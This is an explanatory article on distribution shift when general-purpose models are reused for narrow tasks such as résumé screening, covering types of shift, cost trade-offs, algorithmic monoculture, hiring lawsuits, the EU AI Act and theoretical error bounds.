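# Distribution shift from reusing one model across tasks: why general-purpose models can fail silently in narrow applications

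## What distribution shift is and what changes when a model is reused

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. Many statisticians call this "dataset shift". Such a model gets its rules from patterns in the training examples rather than from a programmer, and those patterns may hold poorly, or not at all, for other kinds of input. Reusing a model makes such differences likely. For example, a hospital might buy a general speech recogniser to transcribe consultations, or an employer might use a chatbot's underlying language model to rank applicants. Each would be applying a model to data and to a question that the model's developers may never have examined.

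### Training, testing and what a score describes

In the simplest case a developer collects examples, each of which pairs an input x with a label y, the verified right answer. For a résumé screener, x is the text of a résumé and y might record whether the person went on to do the job well. The developer sets some examples aside as a test set and trains on the rest. Training means running the model f on the examples, measuring with a loss function l how far each output f(x) lies from its label, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the average loss falls:

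(1/n) · [l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developer wants to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples come, but nobody can compute it without data on that whole population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook on deep learning, treats the average as a practical stand-in for the expectation. The developer uses the test set to check this stand-in. Since the developer did not fit the model to the test examples, a low loss on them indicates that the model captures more than the particular cases in the training set.

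That indication applies only to data like the test set. When a developer splits a dataset at random, both parts come from the same population, so 95 per cent accuracy on the test set indicates 95 per cent accuracy on further data from that population. The textbook describes a start-up that wasted a significant sum of money developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood donated by university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and a test set split off from the same samples would have confirmed it. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption, and most of those differences would be absent among the older men the company intended to test.

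### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let p(x, y) stand for the relative frequency of each combination of input and right answer. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. The term p(y) is how often each answer is correct overall, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with the same answer. The standard types of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

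Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs (or "covariates", in statistics) changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose an employer trained a screening model on résumés from graduates of domestic universities and then opens the job to applicants abroad. Many of the new résumés have degree names, page layouts and career paths that were rare in the training data. A civil engineer from abroad with eight years' experience is as suitable as she would have been before, but the model was trained on very few résumés like hers.

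In label shift, by contrast, the proportion of cases with each correct answer changes, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. Suppose a job board introduces one-click applications, and the share of applicants who are qualified drops from a half to a tenth, although both qualified and unqualified applicants write the same kinds of résumés as before. A screening model passes 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones. Before the change, four in five of the people it passes are qualified. Afterwards, out of every 100 applicants, it passes 8 of the 10 qualified and 18 of the 90 unqualified, so fewer than a third of those it passes are qualified. Its accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so an employer who tracks only accuracy will not see the change.

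Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives job titles and diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples. If an employer changes its "data analyst" post from spreadsheet reporting to statistical programming, a résumé that earned an interview last year should no longer earn one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental study of methods for estimating how common each answer is, calls concept shift the hardest type because the change happens outside the learning procedure. In an extreme case from the textbook, everyone decides overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs would look exactly as before, so only new labels could reveal the change.

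Real shifts usually combine several types. Moving a screener to another country may change the mix of résumés, the share of qualified applicants and the meaning of "qualified" all at once. The type of shift can also depend on how much information the model receives. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples of how a loss of information can affect the covariate-shift property, and a résumé leaves out a great deal about a person. Suppose that evening study predicts success in a job, that no résumé mentions it, and that a new pool of applicants contains far more evening students. The same résumé now deserves a higher score than it did in the old pool, even though the link between people and performance has not changed. A covariate shift among people has therefore become partly a concept shift among résumés. This matters because the standard correction for covariate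 shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data, assumes that the right answers for the same inputs have not changed.

### From dataset shift to foundation models

Statisticians had remedies for parts of this problem well before companies sold general-purpose models. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a method for reweighting training examples under covariate shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) credits Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues with the term "dataset shift" and lists rival names, including "fracture points" and "changes of classification". Separate research on transfer learning, which dates to the 1970s, treated the same situation as an opportunity to use what a model has learned on one task to do better on another. Around 2019, this became the ordinary way to build language software. In *On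 the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named the reused models "foundation models" and warned that any defect in one passes to every system built on it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls sharing models "endemic" to this approach because developers must spread the cost of building a model over many uses.

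A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and offered for many uses, e.g. a large language model or a general speech recogniser. The Stanford group rejected the term, arguing that it hides how unfinished such a model is, but it is still the plainer term for an outsider.

### Adapting a general-purpose model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This step needs no hand-made labels because the text already contains each next word. The resulting model can continue text plausibly. Turning it into a résumé screener requires adaptation, which means fitting an existing model to a new use through instructions, examples, further training or added software.

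The cheapest way to adapt a model is to give it instructions. The employer writes a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 against a job description, and sends it with each résumé. The prompt can also include a few sample résumés with their correct ratings, which is called in-context learning. Neither method changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning does change them, because the developer continues training the model on labelled résumés and updates all or a small part of it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also lists reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favour outputs that earn a high reward. Finally, the model may be one component of a larger system, in which other software extracts the text from a PDF, looks up the job description, passes both to the model and applies a cut-off to the rating it returns. The provider determines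 which of these methods are available. A customer who can only send and receive text can write prompts but cannot fine-tune the model.

Each of these steps changes the system that needs testing. Bommasani and colleagues noted that small rewordings of a prompt could greatly affect performance. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, did sums far better when users put commas in the numbers. The researchers therefore distinguish evaluating the base model from evaluating a task-specific system. The system's performance depends on both the base model and the adaptation, so a good score for the base model does not transfer to the system, or vice versa.

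The version of Apple's on-device language model evaluated in the company's technical report differs from the one outside developers can use. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the version developers can build into their apps, a general base model of roughly 3 billion parameters. Apple's reported results may be accurate, but they concern a configuration that developers cannot ship because it relies on a private add-on for particular tasks such as summarisation.

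Testing a model after adaptation closes only part of the gap. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test NLP models on new data, reports that they typically score a fine-tuned model on a random split of the task's own data. The score therefore measures performance only on data like that dataset.

### Three mismatches that reuse can bring

The textbook types of shift are defined for a fixed task, but the task can change when a model is reused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes shift for a language model as including changes in the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the rule for scoring answers, as well as changes in the inputs. Three mismatches deserve separate treatment because an organisation would need different evidence to rule out each one.

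One change is that a reused model may receive unfamiliar inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that a language model's performance can drop abruptly under a severe shift, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Many developers do not publish their training text, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes that this makes it hard to determine whether test material is new to a model. Researchers who want to be certain have to create inputs they know are unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained from scratch on clean stories generated by GPT-4, and then added typing errors to the stories because the training data should contain hardly any. An employer using a commercial model cannot be as sure whether an input is familiar or unfamiliar to it.

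Task mismatch occurs when users ask a model a question other than the one its training or testing prepared it for, even though the inputs may look familiar. A language model's training text may include millions of résumés, and the model may summarise or rewrite any résumé without error, but its developers may never have tested whether its ratings predict job performance. Résumés on the web usually don't come with a record of how their writers later did in the job, so learning to predict the next word of résumés gives a model little direct evidence about that outcome. Bommasani and colleagues describe the same gap more generally: the training objective is to predict the next word of a document whether or not the document is true, while the user wants text that is true and helpful. Later training on instructions and human ratings can narrow the gap for everyday requests, but it does not by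 itself supply the missing records of job performance. A model's fluency with résumés is arguably what a buyer notices first, but it is poor evidence that the model can choose good employees.

In the third mismatch, the task is nominally the same, but the new user has a different standard for what counts as correct. A transcription that leaves out every "um" and false start makes a good subtitle but a defective verbatim court record. Similarly, one firm may treat an applicant without a degree as unqualified while another does not. This is concept shift caused by a change of user rather than the passage of time. The organisation can often keep the old test inputs and relabel them to the new standard, whereas task mismatch may require a kind of label that nobody has collected, such as performance reviews from people hired two years ago.

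A tool that moves from recruiting English-speaking programmers to recruiting nurses in Poland may well run into all of these at once.

### Silent failure, and failure without shift

A conventional program often stops when it receives something it cannot process. A payroll program that finds a word where it needs a salary, for example, halts with an error message. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that developers catch many ordinary bugs when they compile the code, and that others trigger a warning or an exception while the program runs, whereas machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". A screener that receives a résumé in a language it handles badly still returns a number from 1 to 10, and the next piece of software sorts by it. A silent failure is a wrong output that has the normal form and raises no error or warning.

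A model's confident wrong answers can look much like its right ones. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short answers from the Apple model, all with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100; 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They recorded fifteen features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence itself, and trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. It scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For three other small models, the scores were between 0.54 and 0.64. The paper is a preprint about small models, and wrong answers from larger ones may be easier to detect. The questions were general-knowledge and exam questions, plus some that rested on a false premise. A weak model can get those wrong without any change in the data, so the results are evidence that errors can be hard to notice,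 but not that distribution shift causes them.

Several other causes, including bias and random error, produce the same symptom. Suppose recruiters marked women down for years and their employer trains a screener on those decisions. The screener can keep marking women down even though the firm and the sort of applicants haven't changed, and a test set that treats the recruiters' decisions as correct will count this pattern as accuracy. Random error also persists without a shift, so a model that is wrong on 5 per cent of its test cases should be wrong about as often in use.

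Software faults can be harder to recognise. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four incidents in a running system built around language models, in which error logs, stale alerts or injected summaries leaked into the text that a model received. The model turned this text into confident, false reports to the user, including accounts of nonexistent software releases. The obvious repair is to keep such material out of the model's input, although a stray error log could loosely count as an "unfamiliar input".

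The presence of a shift also doesn't prove that it caused a failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. To attribute a failure to a shift, an investigator needs to compare the same model's error rates on data like its test data and on the new data, with verified labels for both, and rule out a fault in the surrounding software. Records of real incidents often lack that comparison, so investigators need to check the cause of each incident before treating it as evidence about distribution shift.

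## Why organisations reuse models, and who pays for the errors

Organisations usually reuse a model because building a dedicated one costs far more upfront. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many extra mistakes the reused model makes and who bears the losses. In hiring, rejected applicants bear much of the loss, which does not appear in the employer's accounts.

### The cost comparison

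Most of the cost of a dedicated model, which an organisation trains for a single job, is fixed. The organisation pays the same for data, labels, staff and testing whether the model handles ten cases or ten million. If it reuses a general-purpose model instead, the developer covers most of these costs, and the organisation pays only to adapt and test the model, plus a small price for each case.

Let F be the fixed cost, p the price per case, n the number of cases, e the number of errors and k the average cost of an error to the organisation. The total cost of either option is

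F + p · n + k · e

If both options have the same price per case and the dedicated model makes fewer errors, the dedicated model is cheaper overall only when

k > (F_dedicated − F_reused) / (e_reused − e_dedicated)

In an invented example, an employer receives 20,000 job applications. A dedicated screening model would cost $200,000 to build and test, while adapting a general-purpose model would cost $10,000. Both cost the same per application to run, but the reused model makes 1,000 more wrong decisions than the dedicated one. Reuse saves $190,000, so the dedicated model is worth building only if those extra errors cost the employer more than $190 each on average.

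The threshold falls as the number of applications rises. At the same error rates, it is $1,900 per error with 2,000 applications and $19 with 200,000. Very large employers, and vendors that screen applications for hundreds of employers, therefore have more reason than small employers to build their own models.

### What a wrong rejection costs the employer

When a screening model passes an unsuitable applicant, a recruiter wastes time on an interview and can see that it went badly. But the employer never learns how a suitable applicant would have done if the model rejects them and someone else is hired. The employer's loss is the difference between the two people's work, which nobody can measure. That loss may also be small, because if several hundred of the 20,000 applicants could do the job well, losing some of them hardly matters to a firm filling fifty posts.

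Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 extra errors are wrong rejections, and that each of the other 100 wastes $40 of a recruiter's time. The employer then sees a cost of $4,000, or $4 per error, far below $190. Suppose also that each wrongly rejected applicant had a one in 40 chance of getting a job worth $10,000 more to them than their next best option. Their expected losses total $225,000, more than the employer saved. Society as a whole loses less than that, because other applicants got the jobs, but the employer leaves the full $225,000 out of its calculation.

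An employer can find some of these errors by paying for people to do the same task alongside the model. According to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*, the consultancy West Monroe spent six months running an AI sourcing tool from the recruiting platform Gem alongside its own manual selection. The tool left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, and West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust it. The reviewers' preferences don't prove who would have done the job better, but the comparison revealed disagreements that the tool alone would not have shown. An employer that skips such a comparison avoids the expense of six months of duplicate work, so reusing a model costs it less than it should.

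Many employers seem to suspect that their hiring systems reject good candidates. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 665 US recruiters and hiring managers for a 2026 report, and only 21 per cent were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. The survey measured opinion and gives no error rate.

### When a dedicated model would be worse

The example assumes that the dedicated model makes fewer errors, which may well be false when labelled examples are scarce. An employer that hires 50 people a year gets job performance records for those 50 and none for the people it turned down. A model trained from scratch on so few records will learn coincidences, such as three of the best hires having mentioned sailing. It may never learn to link "RN" with "registered nurse", which a general-purpose model will already have learned from its broad training.

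Scarce labels also make testing unreliable. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 50 test cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or nearly 6 percentage points. The employer could not reliably tell whether a dedicated model was five points better or five points worse than a reused one. If the dedicated model makes no fewer errors, it wastes $190,000 however much an error costs. So reuse can be the right choice for a small employer, even when the employer counts every applicant's loss in full. The accuracy of each kind of model on unfamiliar data varies by task and has to be measured by experiment.

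Fine-tuning a general-purpose model requires fewer labels than training one from scratch, but it still requires some. A vendor that serves many employers is better placed to collect them than a single employer.

### What employers are buying

Rising application numbers push employers towards some kind of automation. Greenhouse's data show about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly three times the 2017 figure, IT Brew reports. Goldman Sachs had 360,000 applicants for 2,600 internships in 2025, according to a USA TODAY article by Greta Reich, republished by Money Talks News.

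Most adoption figures come from companies that sell the tools. HireVue (2025), which sells video interviews and assessments, surveyed more than 4,000 HR leaders and employees worldwide and reported that AI use among HR professionals rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2025. In Greenhouse's survey, 54 per cent of candidates said that an AI system had interviewed them. WSOC-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) repeats a Reuters figure of more than 80 per cent of US employers without giving its basis. None of these figures distinguishes between chatbots that draft job adverts and models that rank applicants.

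That difference can be large. Workday sells HR and payroll software to more than 11,500 organisations. In a lawsuit over its screening tools, rejected applicants described their experiences with roughly 600 employers. Workday told the court that only 112 of these had switched on one of the disputed AI features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday has an interest in reporting a low figure here, whereas vendors usually benefit from high ones in their surveys.

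Vendors themselves build on other companies' models. Dina Taylor, HireVue's "chief evangelist", told USA TODAY that the firm's technology uses a third-party large language model together with training on the firm's own research. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, written for corporate buyers, gives more detail. In the AI Interviewer product, OpenAI's models generate questions, hold the conversation and summarise it. In another product, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarises interviews. HireVue scores recorded interviews with 19 models, each for a different competency. It made them by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an open language model that Meta released in 2019, on over 1.5 million interview transcripts. A speech recogniser from another company, Rev.ai, first turns the candidate's answer into text, so a transcription error can affect the score.

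HireVue has thus paid a fixed cost that very few employers could afford, and spreads it over almost 1,000 customers. Each customer still reuses a model, because HireVue trained the scoring models on interviews from its own rating studies, not on that customer's applicants. The company reports a correlation of 0.69 between its scores and those of expert raters, over 99,411 responses. That is fairly close agreement with people who rated interviews, but it does not measure how well the scores predict later job performance.

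The price per case matters less to an employer than to a vendor. Suppose a résumé, job description and prompt total 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually bill). Again using invented prices, screening 20,000 applications costs $40 at $1 per million tokens and $400 at $10 per million. Both sums are small beside $10,000 of fixed cost. But a vendor that screens 100 million applications a year would pay $200,000 at the lower price and $2 million at the higher one. If its customers can't see the weaker model's extra errors, the vendor has little reason to pay for the stronger model.

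The pressure that favours reuse therefore also pushes organisations towards smaller, cheaper models rather than the strongest ones. HireVue's Talent Engagement product runs on Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, although Anthropic also sells a larger model, Opus. The guide does not explain the choice, and speed is as plausible a reason as price.

### Why firms may converge on one algorithm

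When reuse is cheap, many employers may rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Any fault in the shared model then affects all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also lower the quality of hiring when there is no such fault and no distribution shift, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

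In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The candidates have true values x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, which the firms cannot see. A firm can have the candidates ranked by its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's recruiter. Or it can use a single vendor's algorithm, which gives the same list to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

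For the firm that hires second, the algorithm gives the better list if its rival used a recruiter. If its rival used the algorithm, the top candidate on that list is gone, and a firm using the same algorithm would have to take its second choice. The firm's own recruiter would judge the candidates independently and might put first somebody the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that this independent judgment is more useful than the algorithm's second choice when the recruiter and the algorithm are equally accurate. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, its advantage grows until it outweighs the value of independence. At some level of accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods.

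The collective loss appears at this point of indifference. Write U_A and U_H for the expected value of the hire when a firm goes first with the algorithm or with a recruiter. For a firm that goes second, the first letter stands for the rival's method and the second for its own, so U_AH is what it gets with a recruiter after a rival that used the algorithm. Each firm is equally likely to go first or second, so indifference means

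U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used recruiters, the total would be U_H + U_HH. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, which makes U_HH larger than U_AH. Two recruiters would therefore make better hires in total than two copies of the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total is still lower than with recruiters.

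Some invented payoffs illustrate the trap. If both firms use recruiters, each gets 10. If only one adopts the algorithm, it gets 11 and its rival gets 9.5. If both adopt it, each gets 9.6. Each firm does better by adopting, whatever its rival does (11 beats 10, and 9.6 beats 9.5), so both end up with 9.6 instead of 10.

The proof shows that such a loss can occur, but the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are modest. In an example with three candidates, the loss is about 4 per cent. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, the second firm does better by using its rival's list. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from adopting it.

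Distribution shift would add to the loss. Firms choose the algorithm for the accuracy its vendor measured. If it is less accurate on their applicants, they all get worse rankings at the same time, with the same errors.

### Objections to monoculture, and replies

Critics of monoculture have worried more about applicants than about employers. *Picking on the Same Person* raises the concern that shared models would shut the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If there are 100 candidates and 90 posts, ten people go without work either way. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 model.)

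In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely. A shared algorithm leaves a given candidate jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, and two separate algorithms do so in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one in three either way. A person can also come second on every firm's list and get no job, because each firm prefers somebody different.

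This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture excludes more people, but it assumes we know nothing about the algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes with better information. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate ones might not. Reuse under distribution shift can resemble this case, because if a shared model is known to handle foreign qualifications badly, we can predict who will be at the bottom of every list. Their argument also concerns who finally gets a job, and they set aside the earlier stage at which software decides whose application a human reads. A study of 4 million applications examined that earlier stage and found that people who applied to several employers using one vendor were rejected by all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions were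 independent.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a single algorithm encourages people to game it, and find that it could increase or reduce gaming. They take the objections about information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. In practice, somebody would have to pay to collect every firm's data and build every estimate, and reuse is supposed to avoid that expense.

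Perhaps the most compelling objection, in their view, is that monoculture may stop employers from trying unfamiliar kinds of people. They simulated a long series of choosers, each of whom picked whichever of two options had the better record so far. Choosers who all shared one record failed to identify the better option more often than choosers split into groups that each kept their own. With a shared record, an early run of bad luck could put everyone off the better option, and nobody would collect the results that might correct the record. The same could happen to applicants from a college that rarely appears in a shared model's data.

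*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of hiring markets, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in the markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related result in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. They expect the gap to be much smaller outside contrived cases, though a limit of two is not very reassuring. These results add up the value of the people hired, so they do not settle how the losses should be divided between employers and applicants.

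### How liability changes the sum

The law can make an employer pay for errors it would otherwise ignore. In the invented example, a 2 per cent chance of a $9.5 million judgment has an expected cost of $190,000. If the dedicated model removed that risk, the saving would cover the model's cost.

US discrimination law makes organisations liable for only some of their models' errors. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an applicant can challenge a practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group, even if nobody intended it. If a model wrongly rejects 1,000 suitable applicants in equal proportions from every group, they have no such claim.

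The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest proceed, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She held that Workday could be directly liable as an "agent" of the employers because Mobley alleged that it took part in their decisions. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. By October 2026 more than 15,000 had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

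In June 2026 the judge also let people outside California pursue claims under that state's law. The applicants had alleged that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. In September the applicants asked for class status on their other claims. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, and the company denies that they did, saying the tools consider only qualifications.

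The dispute over class status is partly about monoculture. Duane Morris reports the applicants' argument that Workday uses the same screening architecture for all its customers, so a court can judge it once for everyone. Workday replies that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each employer decides whether and how to use them. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If the judge agrees with Workday, applicants would have to sue one by one. Few people will sue over a single rejection, so errors would continue to cost the vendor almost nothing.

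Even a large lawsuit may not establish how many errors occurred. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case do not include it. The case is also poor evidence about distribution shift, since the applicants blame historical hiring data.

Vendors and employers each have reasons to want the other to pay for errors. HireVue tells buyers that the employer is primarily responsible for complying with the law. Miller (2026), in *Legal Risks In Relying On AI For Hiring*, warns employers that buying from an established vendor will not protect them, and advises them to check who indemnifies whom and to validate the tool on their own applicants. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* describes a "liability squeeze" in which courts extend liability to vendors while contracts shift the risk back to customers. Such contracts give vendors less reason to test the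 model on each customer's applicants, although vendors know the most about it.

Two applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, on different grounds in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled reports on job seekers, scoring them from 0 to 5, and that these reports are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that gives people the right to see and dispute such reports. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data from candidates and its customers. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) points out that the law may not cover a vendor that does not assemble information to supply such reports to third parties.

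The statutory damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If each of the 20,000 applicants in the invented example had a $100 claim, damages would total $2 million, over ten times the saving from reuse. But an outside vendor that kept its reports secret would face the same liability even with a perfectly accurate dedicated model. The suit could therefore give vendors a strong reason to disclose scores, which would let applicants challenge some errors, but it would not directly reward a more accurate model.

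### The EU rule on changed purpose

The EU's AI Act addresses reuse by dividing duties between a system's "provider" and its "deployer", who uses somebody else's system. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". The provider of such software has the heaviest duties, including managing risks, documenting the system, testing its accuracy and assessing whether it conforms to the Act. The deployer has lighter duties, such as monitoring the system and arranging human oversight. HireVue classes itself as the provider of its scored assessments and its customers as deployers.

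Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This rule would arguably cover an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The original developer must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk. In that case, the employer could have a duty to test the model but no right to the developer's documents.

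Article 25 raises the cost of the $10,000 option, but it doesn't necessarily make a dedicated model more attractive, because an employer that builds its own screener is also a provider and has the same duties. An employer that buys a finished hiring product and uses it as the vendor intended avoids most of them, so the rule may well lead more employers to share the same few vendors. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring systems to December 2027, so European employers can leave this cost out of the comparison until then.

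## What theory says about error on unfamiliar inputs

The cost comparison treated each model's error rate as a fixed number, but the rate depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose a screening model errs on 2 per cent of familiar résumés, meaning the kinds that were common in its training data, and on 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 90 per cent of applicants send familiar résumés, its overall error rate is

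0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The employer then advertises abroad, and the familiar share drops to 40 per cent:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

The error rate has more than tripled, although the model is unchanged and handles each kind of résumé as well as before. This is a simple case of covariate shift. A vendor who quoted 3.8 per cent would have been right about the old pool of applicants.

An employer who knew both error rates and the new mix could have predicted the 12.8 per cent, but a single overall score doesn't show the two rates separately. A model that erred on 3.8 per cent of both kinds of résumé would have had the same score in the old pool, and its score would not have changed in the new one. If the test set had contained no unfamiliar résumés, nobody would have measured the 20 per cent rate. Much of the theory is about what a developer can conclude from plenty of labelled examples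 from one setting and only unlabelled inputs from another.

### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how high the error can go. They call the setting with labelled examples the source and the new setting the target. In one of their examples, a developer trains a spam filter on the email of current users and then adapts it for a new user. Let h be a model that answers yes or no, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on the source and the target. Apart from a correction for the limited number of inputs, the bound is

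ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

An ordinary test estimates the source error, ε_S(h).

The distance d(S, T) compares the two sets of inputs and needs no labels. Any two models from the family the developer could have chosen disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½ · d(S, T). If one pair disagrees on 5 per cent of domestic résumés and 45 per cent of foreign ones, and no other pair has a wider gap, ½ · d(S, T) is 0.40. Ben-David and colleagues preferred this measure to one that counts every difference between the two sets, because many differences cannot affect the models' errors. For example, foreign résumés may use A4 pages instead of US Letter, but that adds nothing to the distance if no model in the family uses page size.

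The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. If one model errs on 1 per cent of domestic résumés and 3 per cent of foreign ones, λ is at most 0.04.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest total error. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two models disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. By the definition of the distance, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ · d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

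The limit can be far above the actual error, so a large distance allows a large error without making one likely. In the opening example, the unfamiliar share rose from 10 to 60 per cent. If the family includes two models that agree on every familiar résumé and disagree on every unfamiliar one, half the distance is 0.5. The limit is then at least 53.8 per cent, while the actual error is 12.8 per cent. Error can also fall as the distance grows. If the employer had begun to receive only familiar résumés, the error would have dropped from 3.8 to 2 per cent, while half the distance would have risen from zero to 0.1.

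### When the question changes

Task mismatch enters the bound through λ. Suppose a vendor tested its model on whether recruiters shortlisted each applicant, and an employer uses it to predict who will do the job well. If the vendor's and the employer's applicants are of the same kind, the distance is zero. But if the two questions have different answers for 30 per cent of applicants, a single yes or no for each of those people must be wrong on one of the questions, so λ is at least 0.30. It is exactly 0.30 if some model in the family always predicts the recruiters' decision correctly.

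The joint error also sets a floor. No model in the family has a total error below λ, so

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h)

Recruiters' decisions are wrong about job performance for 30 per cent of applicants, so a model that is wrong about those decisions 4 per cent of the time must be wrong about performance between 26 and 34 per cent of the time. Improving the model's score on the vendor's test would not solve the problem, because a model with a perfect score would match the recruiters' decisions and still be wrong about performance for 30 per cent of applicants.

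Ben-David and colleagues expected the right answers to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but an employer who reuses a model for a new question has much less reason to expect it. The employer also can't calculate λ from unlabelled résumés, because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better training method cannot remove the need for a small λ. In one of their examples, shown here with 2,000 points evenly spaced along a line, the points alternate between target and source, starting with a target point at the left end. The right answer is yes for every target point and no for every source point. Each model answers yes to the left of some cut-off and no to the right of it. Any stretch of the line contains almost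 equal numbers of source and target points, so the distance between source and target is tiny. The right answer at each point never changes, so the example meets the definition of covariate shift. Yet a model that makes no errors on the source gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong.

Real data are rarely this extreme. More practically, the paper also notes that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both settings, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Because hardly any two résumés are identical, an employer's data could almost never contradict the assumption that the right answer for the same résumé has not changed.

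### Importance weighting and its limits

If covariate shift does hold, a developer can correct for it by giving each source example a weight:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

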